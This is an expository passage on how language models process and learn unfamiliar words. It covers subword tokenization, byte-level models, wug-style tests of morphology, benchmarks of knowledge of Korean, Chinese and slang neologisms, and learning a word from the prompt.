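A neural language model, unlike the large construction grammar, can respond to *Venmo me ten dollars* even if *Venmo* never appeared as a verb in its training text. Early neural models had much more trouble with new words because they read and wrote whole words from a fixed vocabulary.

### From an "unknown" symbol to pieces of words

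A model that works with whole words stores an embedding for each one and scores the entire vocabulary every time it writes a word. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) report in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* that developers of translation systems typically limited the vocabulary to between 30,000 and 50,000 words. The software replaced all words outside the vocabulary with a single "unknown" symbol. *The waiter florped the soup* and *The waiter flambéed the soup* therefore reached the model as the same sentence. The replacement removed even the ending *-ed*, and the model could never write either verb.

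Sennrich and his co-authors looked at 100 rare words in German text and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A translator who had never met these words could handle most of them piece by piece. So they adapted byte-pair encoding, a method for compressing data, to split words into pieces:

1. Split every word in the training text into letters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
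3. Join the most frequent pair into a new piece everywhere it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose the text consists of *it* (12 times), *soup* (8), *leg* (7), *bot* (6), *burned* (5) and *cooked* (4), and that the leftmost pair wins a tie. Nine merges give these pieces:

| Merge | New piece | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *it* | 12 |
| 2 | *ed* | 9 (5 in *burned*, 4 in *cooked*) |
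| 3 to 5 | *so*, *sou*, *soup* | 8 |
| 6 and 7 | *le*, *leg* | 7 |
| 8 and 9 | *bo*, *bot* | 6 |

The vocabulary now contains the alphabet and these nine pieces. To split a new word, the program applies the same merges in the same order. *Florped* becomes *f*, *l*, *o*, *r*, *p* and *ed*, so the model can at least use the past-tense ending.

The coined compound *soupbot* splits into *soup* and *bot*, which carry much of its meaning. A soupbot is presumably a bot related to soup, though it might cook soup or review it. *Legit*, a clipping of *legitimate*, splits into *leg* and *it*, neither of which has anything to do with being genuine.

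Real vocabularies come from many thousands of merges, so common words are usually single pieces. An odd split matters little when the word is common in the training text, because the model can learn what *leg* followed directly by *it* means, much as people learn what *hot dog* means. The pieces are most likely to mislead the model when the word is rare or newer than the model.

Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on English-to-German translation. Of about 44,000 words in the test, 1,168 had never occurred in the training text. On those words, a system that used the "unknown" symbol had an F1 score of 0, despite a German vocabulary of 500,000 words. A system with 90,000 pieces scored 33.6. An older system that fell back on a bilingual dictionary did slightly better at 36.8, probably because many of the words were names that it could copy. On the wider group of rare words, the system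 with pieces scored 41.8 and the dictionary system 36.8.

The "unknown" symbol did at least mark the gap, as the toy parser's failed lookup did.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-pair encoding is still the standard method of splitting text into subword pieces, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). Developers choose the pieces before training the model, and, as *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out, the model cannot revise them afterwards.

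The alternative is to read bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. The usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. A model with 256 byte values and a few special symbols can therefore read and write any word. It receives *legit* as five letters, the same five that begin *legitimate*. They are a better clue to the meaning than the pieces *leg* and *it*, though the model still needs context to work it out.

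Byte sequences are much longer than sequences of larger pieces, so byte-level models need more computation. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that the pieces used by Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, average 3.84 bytes each on Chinese Wikipedia, so a byte-level model would need almost four times as many steps for the same text. One remedy is to group bytes into patches. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes the Byte Latent Transformer, which starts a new patch where a small model has difficulty predicting the next byte. With 8 billion parameters, it performed about as well as models that use byte-pair encoding.

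Developers can also convert an existing model to work without a fixed list of pieces, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) did this with patches, and the converted models stayed competitive on standard benchmarks and excelled at tasks that involve individual characters. *One Byte, One Token* converted a model with 27 billion parameters without using patches. The converted model kept most of the original's ability and could work on characters directly, but it ran more slowly and lost some of its knowledge about characters. So language models no longer need a fixed list of pieces, though removing it still has drawbacks.

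### The wug test

Splitting words into pieces lets a model take in any new word, but the model may still handle the word badly. Linguists had a way to test how people handle new words long before language models existed. For *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psycholinguist Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of a birdlike animal and told them it was a *wug*. She then showed them two of the animals and asked them to complete *There are two ____*. Because *wug* and *gutch* were invented words, children could not have memorised their plurals, as they might have memorised *witches*.

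The children gave the right plural for *wug* 91% of the time, but for *gutch* only 36% of the time. Yet 91% of them could say *glasses*, which has the same ending as *gutches*, so many knew a word that followed the pattern before they could apply the pattern to new words.

Berko also asked for the past tense of *gling*. Three quarters of the adults said *glang* or *glung*, following verbs like *sing* and *cling*, while most children said *glinged*. A wug test therefore shows that speakers can inflect words they have not memorised, but not whether they do so by applying a rule or by copying similar words.

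*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on 30 invented nouns in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy in forming plurals depended more on how many people speak the language than on how complex its grammar is, most likely because larger communities write more text. Access to individual letters does not guarantee human-like answers. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested models that read text character by character. Given two forms of an invented Spanish verb, the models had to produce a third, as 107 native speakers had done in an earlier experiment. The models learned the irregular pattern but did not extend it to the invented verbs as the speakers did.

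### Does the model use a rule or copy similar words?

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model generalises by applying a rule or by comparing a word with similar ones. They looked at nouns that English speakers make from adjectives with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-ish* always take *-ness* (*selfishness*) and those in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. Where a pattern is regular, both methods give the same answer, so only the variable endings can show which one a model uses.

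They chose GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, because its training text is public. They made up 50 adjectives for each ending, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in that text. Then they compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the two nouns.

To interpret the answers, they trained two much simpler programs on the real adjectives and nouns in the same text. One infers rules, such as "use *-ity* after *-tive*", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every example and picks the ending used by the examples most similar to the new word. They trained each program in two versions, one that counts every word once and one that counts every occurrence. The table gives the better version's agreement with GPT-J, along with how often GPT-J and the later GPT-4 agreed with the majority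 of 22 native speakers:

| Ending | Rules and GPT-J | Analogy and GPT-J | GPT-J and people | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89% | 89% | 89% | 96% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| *-ive* | 66% | 69% | 63% | 44% |
| *-ous* | 66% | 70% | 50% | 40% |

For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule program chooses *-ity*, because most similar adjectives take it. But *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the training text and *manipulativity* only 26 times, so the analogy program that counts occurrences chooses *pepulativeness*. GPT-J makes the same choice.

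Hofmann and colleagues also make an argument from real words. If GPT-J formed *selfishness* by rule, the noun's frequency in training should not affect how strongly the model prefers it. But for every ending they tested, including the most regular ones, GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when it had occurred more than 100 times in training than when it had occurred at most ten times. They conclude that the model stores individual nouns and extends them by analogy, with no rule for any of the endings.

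That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The analogy program's lead on the invented words is only three or four percentage points, and for *-ive* it is not statistically significant. The effect of frequency shows that GPT-J remembers regular nouns, which counts against theories in which speakers never store what a rule can produce. But a system that memorises common nouns and applies a rule to new ones would show the same effect.

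Given two options, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people less than half the time on *-ive* and *-ous*. The analogy program that counts each word once agreed best with people. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas the models give too much weight to a few very frequent words. People also find a rare word like *precancellation* familiar because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J showed no such advantage.

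### Evidence for something like a rule

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the first sound of the next word and not on its spelling (*a university*, *an hour*). In the embeddings of three small models, they found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest, using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as *apple* and *banana*. The direction also correctly classified almost all the words whose spelling and sound disagree, with 41 of 41 in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third.

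Kim and Lee then made up words as embeddings, with no spelling. Each embedding resembled those of real words, and they could move it along the vowel direction while leaving everything else unchanged. They put it into a sentence in Chinese, which has no articles, and asked the models to translate the sentence into English. As they moved the embedding towards the vowel side, the models switched from *a* to *an*. The same method worked for similar choices in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

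This looks much more like a rule, since a single property decides the choice for a word the model has never seen. Kim and Lee claim only that the behaviour is rule-like. An analogy program that compared words by their first sound alone would make the same choices. The two studies are probably compatible, with models behaving as if they had a rule where nearly all similar words agree, and relying on particular words where similar words differ.

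Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound. Moving the embedding had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. A model may therefore use a pattern correctly in its writing but answer questions about it wrongly, so tests that rely on such questions may miss what the model can do.

### Constructions with unusual words

In *He hammered the metal flat*, the construction itself conveys that the hammering made the metal flat. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald showed that small models can learn the form of a rare construction without seeing it. They removed every sentence with the pattern of *a beautiful five days* from the training text, and the models still preferred that pattern to scrambled versions, apparently because they had learned from related phrases such as *a few days*.

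The meaning of a construction seems to be harder to learn than its form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned the form of *let alone* but not its meaning. The larger GPT-4o also sometimes gets the meaning wrong. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave it a sentence saying that some people did not accept Beecher as a preacher, *let alone as a Man of God*. GPT-4o wrongly concluded that people found it easier to accept him as a man of God.

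Scivetti and colleagues tested whether a model that reads a sentence can judge if a second sentence follows from it or contradicts it. The first part of the test covered eight constructions, using sentences with unusual words such as *I brushed my hair smooth*, which implies that the brushing made the hair smooth. The second part used sentences with the same form as a common construction but a different meaning. *A famous emperor buried scholars alive* has the same structure as the sentence about hair, but the burying did not cause the scholars to be alive.

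| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common construction, unusual words (435 items) | 90% | 88% | 90% | 74% |
| Same form, different construction (99 items) | 83% | 58% | 46% | 52% |

On the first part, the two OpenAI models did about as well as people. On the second, all three models did much worse than people, often because they applied the meaning of the more common construction. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the first part to 96% but did not improve its score on the second. The human figures measure how much the researchers agreed with one another, so ordinary readers might score lower. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

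The words in this test were only rare in their constructions, so the models might have seen some of the combinations before. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* by inventing the nouns. In one item, Jim rinses a *glempkit*, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, and then he *sipped the glempkit*. Nobody can sip a container, so the reader has to take the word to mean its contents, as in *drink the bottle*. In another item, four sentences present *tropmir* as a substance, and then Jim *chipped the tropmir*, so the reader has to take the word to mean the container.

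Two native speakers found the first kind of sentence more natural in 94% of cases. The figure was 85% for Qwen3-32B, 75% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. With real nouns such as *bottle*, GPT-4o-mini had scored 99%, so most of its success there probably came from familiarity with the particular words. The ranking of Qwen3-32B above GPT-5.4 is less certain, because Bonial and colleagues measured the probability Qwen3-32B assigned to each sentence but asked GPT-5.4 to choose.

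### What speakers avoid saying

People also learn where not to extend a pattern. English speakers say *the sleeping cat* and *the cat is asleep* but avoid *the asleep cat*, although its meaning is clear. In 2011 Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people extend this restriction to invented adjectives that begin with *a-*. Bonial and colleagues tested models on *the asneld cat* and *the cat that was asneld*, with *blelming* as a comparison. Even the largest models did not disfavor *asneld* before the noun as people do. They also too readily accepted *Sarah brulmed her sister the document* after reading sentences in which *brulm* meant something like "transport".

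Bonial and colleagues explain this by saying that text contains no record of the combinations that speakers avoided. This is only partly convincing, because each time a model predicts the next token, training lowers the probability of the tokens that did not come next. A model therefore gets evidence that people rarely write *the asleep cat*, but the models failed to carry that evidence over to a new word of the same type. Splitting words into pieces may contribute, since a model that receives *asneld* as *as* and some other pieces may not connect it with *asleep*.

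A model can guess from patterns it has already learned that *soupbot* is a noun, that its plural is *soupbots*, and that somebody who *soupbotted me some lentils* probably got lentils to me. It cannot work out from those patterns what a soupbot does, that *legit* means "genuine", or whether people would say *the asneld cat*. These depend on speakers' conventions, so a model can learn them only from text that shows them or from somebody who explains them.

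## How well language models know words newer than their training data

A language model that defines a recent word correctly may have learned the word from its training data, or it may have inferred the meaning from the word's parts or the sentence around it.

Researchers can test whether a model remembers a word or works out its meaning by comparing the date the word first appeared with the model's training cutoff. They ask the model to define the word both alone and with a sentence that uses it. If the word is older than the cutoff, a correct definition could come from memory or from the word's parts. If it is newer, the model can use only the parts when it sees the word alone, and any improvement when it sees the sentence measures what it learned from that single example.

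### A dated list of Korean words

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) is the fullest test of this kind, covering 4,271 new Korean words and phrases. Korean is a hard case because its speakers readily cut words into syllables and recombine them. *Hokangseu*, a holiday spent at a hotel, blends "hotel" with the French *vacances*. *Gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words.

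Lexicographers' books supplied 2,954 of the entries, and software found the rest. It extracted 3.9 million candidates from 12.8 million documents, including newspapers, chat messages, video comments and transcribed speech, and ranked them by how closely they resembled known neologisms. It then discarded established words from the top 2,000. A language model used dated examples to judge whether each remaining candidate was new in Korean around the year it first appeared. A separate search covered the web and video captions. A human annotator checked 200 of the software's choices and accepted 95.5%.

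Each entry has a year, either from a dated source or from the earliest use the researchers could find with the right meaning. Where they could compare these years with lexicographers' dates, 90% agreed to within a year. They left out old Korean words with new senses, like *slop* in English, because it is hard to establish when a sense became current.

Kim and colleagues tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. Thirteen are proprietary, meaning that a company runs them and controls access, and eight are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. The models had to define words, choose the right word for a gap in a sentence from four options, and identify how a word was formed (for example by compounding or abbreviation). Another language model, always from a different company, marked each definition as exact, partial or wrong. Only exact definitions count in this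 table, and "don't know" counts as wrong:

| Task | Proprietary, older words | Proprietary, newer words | Open-weight, older words | Open-weight, newer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define, word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define, with one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose from four | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |
| Identify formation, word alone | 53.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
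| Identify formation, with definition | 57.2% | 59.3% | 25.1% | 31.1% |

"Older" and "newer" here mean before and after each model's training cutoff. One sentence of context nearly triples the proprietary models' score on newer words, but they still define fewer than a third of them exactly.

Models probably got most of the 11.1% by guessing from the words' parts. Proprietary models defined 19.5% of the newer words whose form makes the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. Form also mattered for older words, where they defined 39% of noun phrases but 23% of abbreviations, which leave out most of what a reader could use to work out the meaning. Some errors came from parts that look familiar, such as the acronym in the Korean for *TACO trade*, which is spelled like the food.

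The models behind these averages scored very differently. Google's Gemini 3 Flash defined 64.9% of older words and 25.8% of newer ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol defined 57.5% and 19.5%. Solar Pro 4, from the Korean company Upstage, defined 30.0% and 1.2%, so a model from a Korean developer doesn't necessarily know new Korean words. The latest models' scores on newer words are less precise because few words are newer than their training data. GPT-5.6 sol was tested on only 82 such words, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

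The high scores on the multiple-choice task are weaker evidence of understanding. Proprietary models chose correctly for 85.9% of the words they could not define, but a model can do this by eliminating the other options. Kim and colleagues made elimination easier by removing wrong options that also fitted the gap.

### Why models know the newest words least

Language models' knowledge of new words declines well before their training cutoff. GPT-5.6 sol, whose cutoff is February 2026, defined 71% of the words from 2020 in the lexicographers' annual reports, 46% of those from 2023 and 41% of those from 2024. It defined 42% of the words from 2025 that the software collected from the web, and 26% of those from 2026. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Some other models did worse, including Solar Pro 4, at about 1%.

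One reason models know newer words less well is that few documents contain a word in its first years. In Kim and colleagues' documents, the median word at most a year old at a model's cutoff had appeared in 6 documents, and the median word at least five years old had appeared in 14. Models were better at defining words with more mentions. Their scores also rose about 3.5 percentage points for each year of a word's age after the researchers controlled for mentions. The documents are only a rough stand-in for the training data, though, and include little text from after 2024.

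Another reason is that a model's knowledge may thin out before the cutoff its developer states. To find these effective cutoffs, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a particular hotel. They chose questions that nobody could have answered before the event. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm found the event dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

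The drop for xAI's Grok-4 came in late 2024, matching the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace such a test, because Grok-4's answer was a year too early and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years before its stated cutoff.

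Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops in its scores went through separate phases of training. I would be careful about reading the earlier drop that way. Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two versions of Mistral Medium come from four companies, yet all show a drop within the same eight days of February 2023. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may have used the same collections of web text. Low scores can also reflect refusals, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events.

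For KoAGE, Kim and colleagues relied on stated cutoffs, or on release dates where a company had published none. If a model's knowledge ends ten months before the date they used, the benchmark counts words from those ten months as older, though the model has hardly seen them. News events are also easier to learn than new words. On average, about ten news outlets had covered each event that Pęzik and colleagues selected, so a model could pass their test for a given month and still have seen almost none of that month's slang.

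### Web search

Kim and colleagues let three models search the web for the 46 words that were newer than all three cutoffs. These are the shares that each model defined exactly:

| Model | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 22% | 41% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 41% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

Search helped much more than an example sentence did. For nine of the 46 words, all three models failed even with search. For two of those nine, at least one model had given the right definition from an example sentence, so an example can make clear what search results miss. Part of the remaining gap comes from imprecise definitions, since GPT-5.6 sol got another 22% partly right and only 6% wrong. How much a model searches may also matter, as Gemini made fewer than two queries for every five words and scored lowest.

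The test favours search, because the researchers must have found nearly all of these words online, where a search engine could also find text about them. It would find nothing about a word that a group of friends made up last week.

### How much the scores can bear

Language models can probably cope in practice with many more new words than they can define exactly. On the 1,225 words that appeared in both the sentence test and the multiple-choice test, proprietary models gave an exact definition for 50.3% and an at least partly right one for 80.6%. A partly right definition has a related meaning but the wrong scope or focus, such as defining *slop* as a general insult. A reader with that understanding could still follow many sentences that use the word.

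A language model gave these marks, and Kim and colleagues compared its marks on 150 answers with a human rater's. The two agreed on whether a definition was exact in 89.3% of cases and on the three-way mark in 81.3%, close to the 84.0% agreement between two human raters on the three-way mark. But the model agreed with the human rater on 91% of definitions written from the word alone and only 72% of those written from a sentence using the word. The improvement from seeing one sentence is therefore less certain than the low scores without one.

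A word may have circulated before its earliest known use, so the dates are upper bounds. In a check of 100 entries, a person found an earlier use for 16%, and the researchers then searched more deeply. A word dated too late might already be in the training data of a model for which it counts as new, which would raise the scores on newer words. The effect seems small, because proprietary models still defined 10% to 13% of the newer words from the word alone when Kim and colleagues tightened the definition of a newer word, for example by requiring a first use at least a year after the cutoff.

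The test also understates what the best systems can do. Kim and colleagues set reasoning models to reason as little as possible, and told all models not to guess when they didn't know a word. The newest models tested came out between June and August 2026, and several were the smaller or cheaper versions in their families. More reasoning would probably help most with words that a model can work out from their parts, but it cannot help a model recall a word it has never seen.

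There is also no human score for comparison, and many Koreans would surely fail to define many of these words. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did test people on parts of a different set of new Korean words. Linguistics students did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at filling gaps in sentences and identifying the words behind a blend. GPT-5.4 did better than the human group as a whole at assigning technical terms to their fields.

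### Other languages and slang

KoNeoBench contains 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean news between 2020 and 2024. When it was compiled, absence from a dictionary proved to be weak evidence that a string was a new word. Software searched five years of news and found 1,627,371 strings missing from the standard dictionary. Most were fragments, misspellings or other errors, and lexicographers accepted 1,269 as new words. They found another 516 by searching for phrases such as "a neologism called".

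Lee and colleagues did not divide the words by each model's cutoff, but their results were similar to Kim and colleagues'. Models defined more recent words less well, and an example sentence raised the scores and reduced the decline. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, averaged 7.49 out of 10 from the word alone and 8.69 with an example. It filled only 66% of the gaps correctly in the multiple-choice task, where KoAGE's best models exceeded 95%, probably because Lee and colleagues deliberately included wrong options that were plausible in the sentence. Multiple-choice scores depend so much on the wrong options that comparing them across benchmarks makes little sense.

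*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese internet expressions. Kimi-K2.5, from a Chinese company, defined 67.7% from the expression alone, while GPT-5.1 defined 50.9% and most models fewer than 40%. GPT-5.1 did particularly badly with expressions that depend on Chinese writing, such as abbreviations made from the initials of romanised words, defining 47% of them compared with 77% for Kimi-K2.5.

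GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the expressions. The three models defined 37% to 50% of these when given one example sentence for each, and 53% to 67% when given three. The gains were smaller in KoAGE, where one sentence enabled proprietary models to define 25.8% of the newer words they had not known and 39.8% of the older ones. One difference is that Kim and colleagues used sentences written by people, whereas Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the definition and had it write the sentences. Sentences written that way may give away more of the meaning than ordinary ones.

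Models can also misunderstand slang that has existed for years, especially words that have everyday meanings too. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, collected 1,024 sentences containing queer slang and checked some of the models' definitions by hand. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% right and Meta's Llama 4 Scout got 64%. Both tended to give the everyday meaning of words like *bear*. When the prompt included a sentence and explained that the term was queer slang, the scores rose to 100% and 90%. Both models failed to define *lesbotorium* by itself but worked it out from its sentence. Each score comes from only 50 answers, and the improvement can't be attributed to the sentence alone because the prompt also identified the term as queer slang.

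Producing a slang word is harder for language models than recognising it. Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (*Far Out*, 2026) removed Australian and Indian slang, such as *prepone* (to move an event to an earlier time), from example sentences. Seven small models supplied the missing expression 2% of the time, or 4% for those given a hint to use regional slang. When choosing from four options, they were right 49% of the time. Filling the gap without options is a strict test, because several expressions usually fit and only one counts as correct. The models' wrong answers often made sense but were not regional expressions.

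*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) is the best-known early study, and it shows that one unknown word can lead a system to mistranslate a whole sentence. The researchers took 100 English sentences with new words and replaced each new word with a common one that fitted. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and commercial translation services correctly translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, and 67% to 73% of the altered ones. One translation rendered *doomscrolling* as something like "doom rolling". Models with later training cutoffs did better, but words that emerged before 2020 still caused problems. Those systems are now several generations old, but the pattern matches the Korean results.

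### Knowing a word but not how people made it

Models can often define a word without being able to identify how speakers formed it. KoNeoBench tests whether models can recover the original words behind 396 blends and abbreviations, such as *danmato*, from *dalda* ("sweet") and *tomato*. No model reached an F1 score above 50.

Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in Chinese. Many of the expressions they tested replace characters with similar-sounding ones. One, pronounced *shi le zhi*, stands for a phrase meaning "to have lost one's wits". Kimi-K2.5 explained it correctly, but when asked to restore the original phrase, it gave the word for dementia. It failed to restore 27.9% of the similar-sounding expressions it could define, and the other four models the researchers examined closely failed on 24% to 54%. When the models failed, they usually gave a phrase with much the same meaning. Ordinary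 text seldom places such an expression next to its source, so a model has more chances to learn the meaning than the origin.

In KoAGE, giving proprietary models a word's definition improved their analysis of its form by 10.8 percentage points for newer words but only 3.3 points for older ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. A simpler explanation for much of this result is that a definition adds little when the model already knows the word. Among older words, the definition raised scores by 5.3 points on those that models had failed to define and by 0.2 points on those they had defined. Some of the remaining errors also involve distinctions on which human annotators disagree, such as whether a word is a blend or an abbreviation.

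### Machines that coin words

KoAGE also tests whether models coin words as people do. In one task, a model receives the parts of a word it could not define, such as "hotel" and "*vacances*", and has to build the word. In 37.4% of cases, proprietary models produced the exact word people use; open-weight models did so in 11.1%. Giving proprietary models the word's meaning as well raised their score by only half a point. In a small set of words that Kim and colleagues examined more closely, the models used the same method as people, such as blending, 82% of the time. They differed mostly in how much of each part they kept and in what order.

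The other task simulates a community. Kim and colleagues chose 25 words whose origins they could trace, and reconstructed the setting in which each arose. Four copies of a model, each with its own character, chatted through twelve episodes about something that had no name yet, such as Buddhist-style merchandise popular with young customers. Nobody told them to invent a word. The researchers then asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and counted a success if at least two gave the same one.

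Groups of proprietary models arrived at a shared name in 68.9% of sessions, and GPT-5.6 sol did so every time. The rate depended heavily on the prompt. In a test with three models, groups coined a name in 8% to 24% of sessions when they had neither characters nor a reminder of how Korean forms words, and in 88% to 94% when they had both. About 32% of the groups' names were abbreviations, compared with 16% of the words that people had coined for the same things. When the reminder mentioned only ways of shortening words, the share of abbreviations rose to 44%. The researchers' wording therefore somewhat influenced what the models invented, and 25 words are too few to establish what models would do without it.

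Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, had GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model invent 58,197 slang expressions with definitions and examples, and compared them with 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary. People's slang was divided fairly evenly between new forms and existing words with new meanings, but the models, when free to choose, strongly preferred new forms. KoAGE could not have detected this difference, because it leaves out new senses of existing words. GPT-4o's coinages also averaged 2.4 to 2.6 parts, compared with 2.0 for people's.

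The human entries were often about sex, money and other people, while GPT-4o's were about energy, excitement and laughter. Wu and Sun suspect this is because training steers models away from offensive text. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce entries on different subjects.

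## Learning a word or rule from the prompt, and keeping it

As the Korean tests showed, a language model can learn a new word from one example in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This makes learning very fast, but it also means the model won't know the word in the next conversation.

### How a definition in the prompt works

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and then updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The model computes a query q for the current token, which represents what to look for, and a key k and a value for every token so far. The weight that the current token gives to token i is, leaving out a scaling factor,

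w_i = e^(q · k_i) / (the sum of e^(q · k_j) over all tokens j so far)

The product q · k is large when a key matches the query. The model computes weights from these products, adds up the values in proportion to them, and uses the sum to update the current token's list.

Suppose the prompt begins *To florp is to spill* and later has *The waiter florped the soup*. If the match scores at *florped* are 3 for *spill*, 1 for *is* and 0 for *to*, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The list for *florped* now contains mostly information from *spill*, so later layers can treat the word much like *spilled*. Real models need several steps for this. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described attention mechanisms called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and take information from whatever followed it, where a definition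 is likely to be.

The parameters that produce the queries and keys are the same for every prompt. The meaning of *florp* exists only in the lists that the model computed from this prompt. These lists serve much the same purpose as Neeleman's "temporary lexicon".

### WinoDict

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first measured tests of the ability to learn a word from the prompt. It adapts puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In *The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence*, *they* refers to the councilmen, but it would refer to the demonstrators if the verb were *advocated*. *WinoDict* replaces the deciding word with an invented one and adds a definition. For example, to *plest* is to be scared of something or want to avoid it.

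The best model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and five solved puzzles in its prompt. Guessing would score 50%:

| Source of the puzzles | PaLM, original word | PaLM, invented word | People, invented word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd (180 puzzles) | 95.6% | 78.6% | 91.7% |
| WinoGrande (316 puzzles) | 85.8% | 68.5% | 83.3% |

PaLM scored 52% without the definitions, so it was using them when it had them, though not as well as the volunteers did. Long definitions were the hardest. On the Winograd puzzles, replacing the definition with a synonym raised the score to 88.4%. PaLM did worse when the researchers gave an existing word a new meaning than when they invented a word, which suggests that the old meaning interfered.

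The definitions described ordinary English words, so a model could have worked out that *plest* means *fear*, swapped it back in, and solved the original puzzle. To test this, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote twenty puzzles around meanings that English has no single word for, such as the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76%, about as well as before, so it probably wasn't just substituting familiar words, though twenty puzzles is a small sample.

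### Practising on thousands of words

PaLM had learned to use definitions only as a side effect of predicting text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models directly on learning words from examples, with a method they call Minnow:

1. Choose a fairly uncommon word, such as *ski*, and collect five sentences that use it.
2. Replace the word in all five with a placeholder token.
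3. Put the sentences in a row and train the model to predict them, one token after another.
4. Repeat with thousands of other words, always using the same placeholder.

The placeholder stands for *ski* in one row and for something else in the next, so a model cannot store a meaning for it. The model can improve its predictions for the fifth sentence only by using the first four.

Wang and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on 5.8 or 7.8 million tokens, roughly what a child hears in a year. In the test, the models saw a sentence with a hidden word and example sentences for four words, and had to choose which word belonged. Guessing would score 25%. The small models scored 72% and 77%, while Llama 3 8B, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and 78%. The subject matter can reveal the answer, since a sentence about snow probably goes with other sentences about snow.

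The researchers then used Minnow on Llama 3, which raised its score from 78% to 87%. A harder test used sentences that had nothing in common but grammar. From *A dax needs two people* and *She dax at the group*, the model had to recognise which *dax* was the noun and which the verb in new sentences on other subjects. Llama's accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, where guessing would score 50%.

Wang and colleagues froze all of Llama 3 8B except the lists of numbers for the placeholder and for a token that separates sentences. Each token has one list of 4,096 numbers for reading and another for writing, so this training changed only 16,384 of about 8 billion parameters. Llama must therefore already have had most of the ability. The placeholder probably signals that the word's meaning is somewhere in the prompt, which an invented spelling like *dax* doesn't reliably do.

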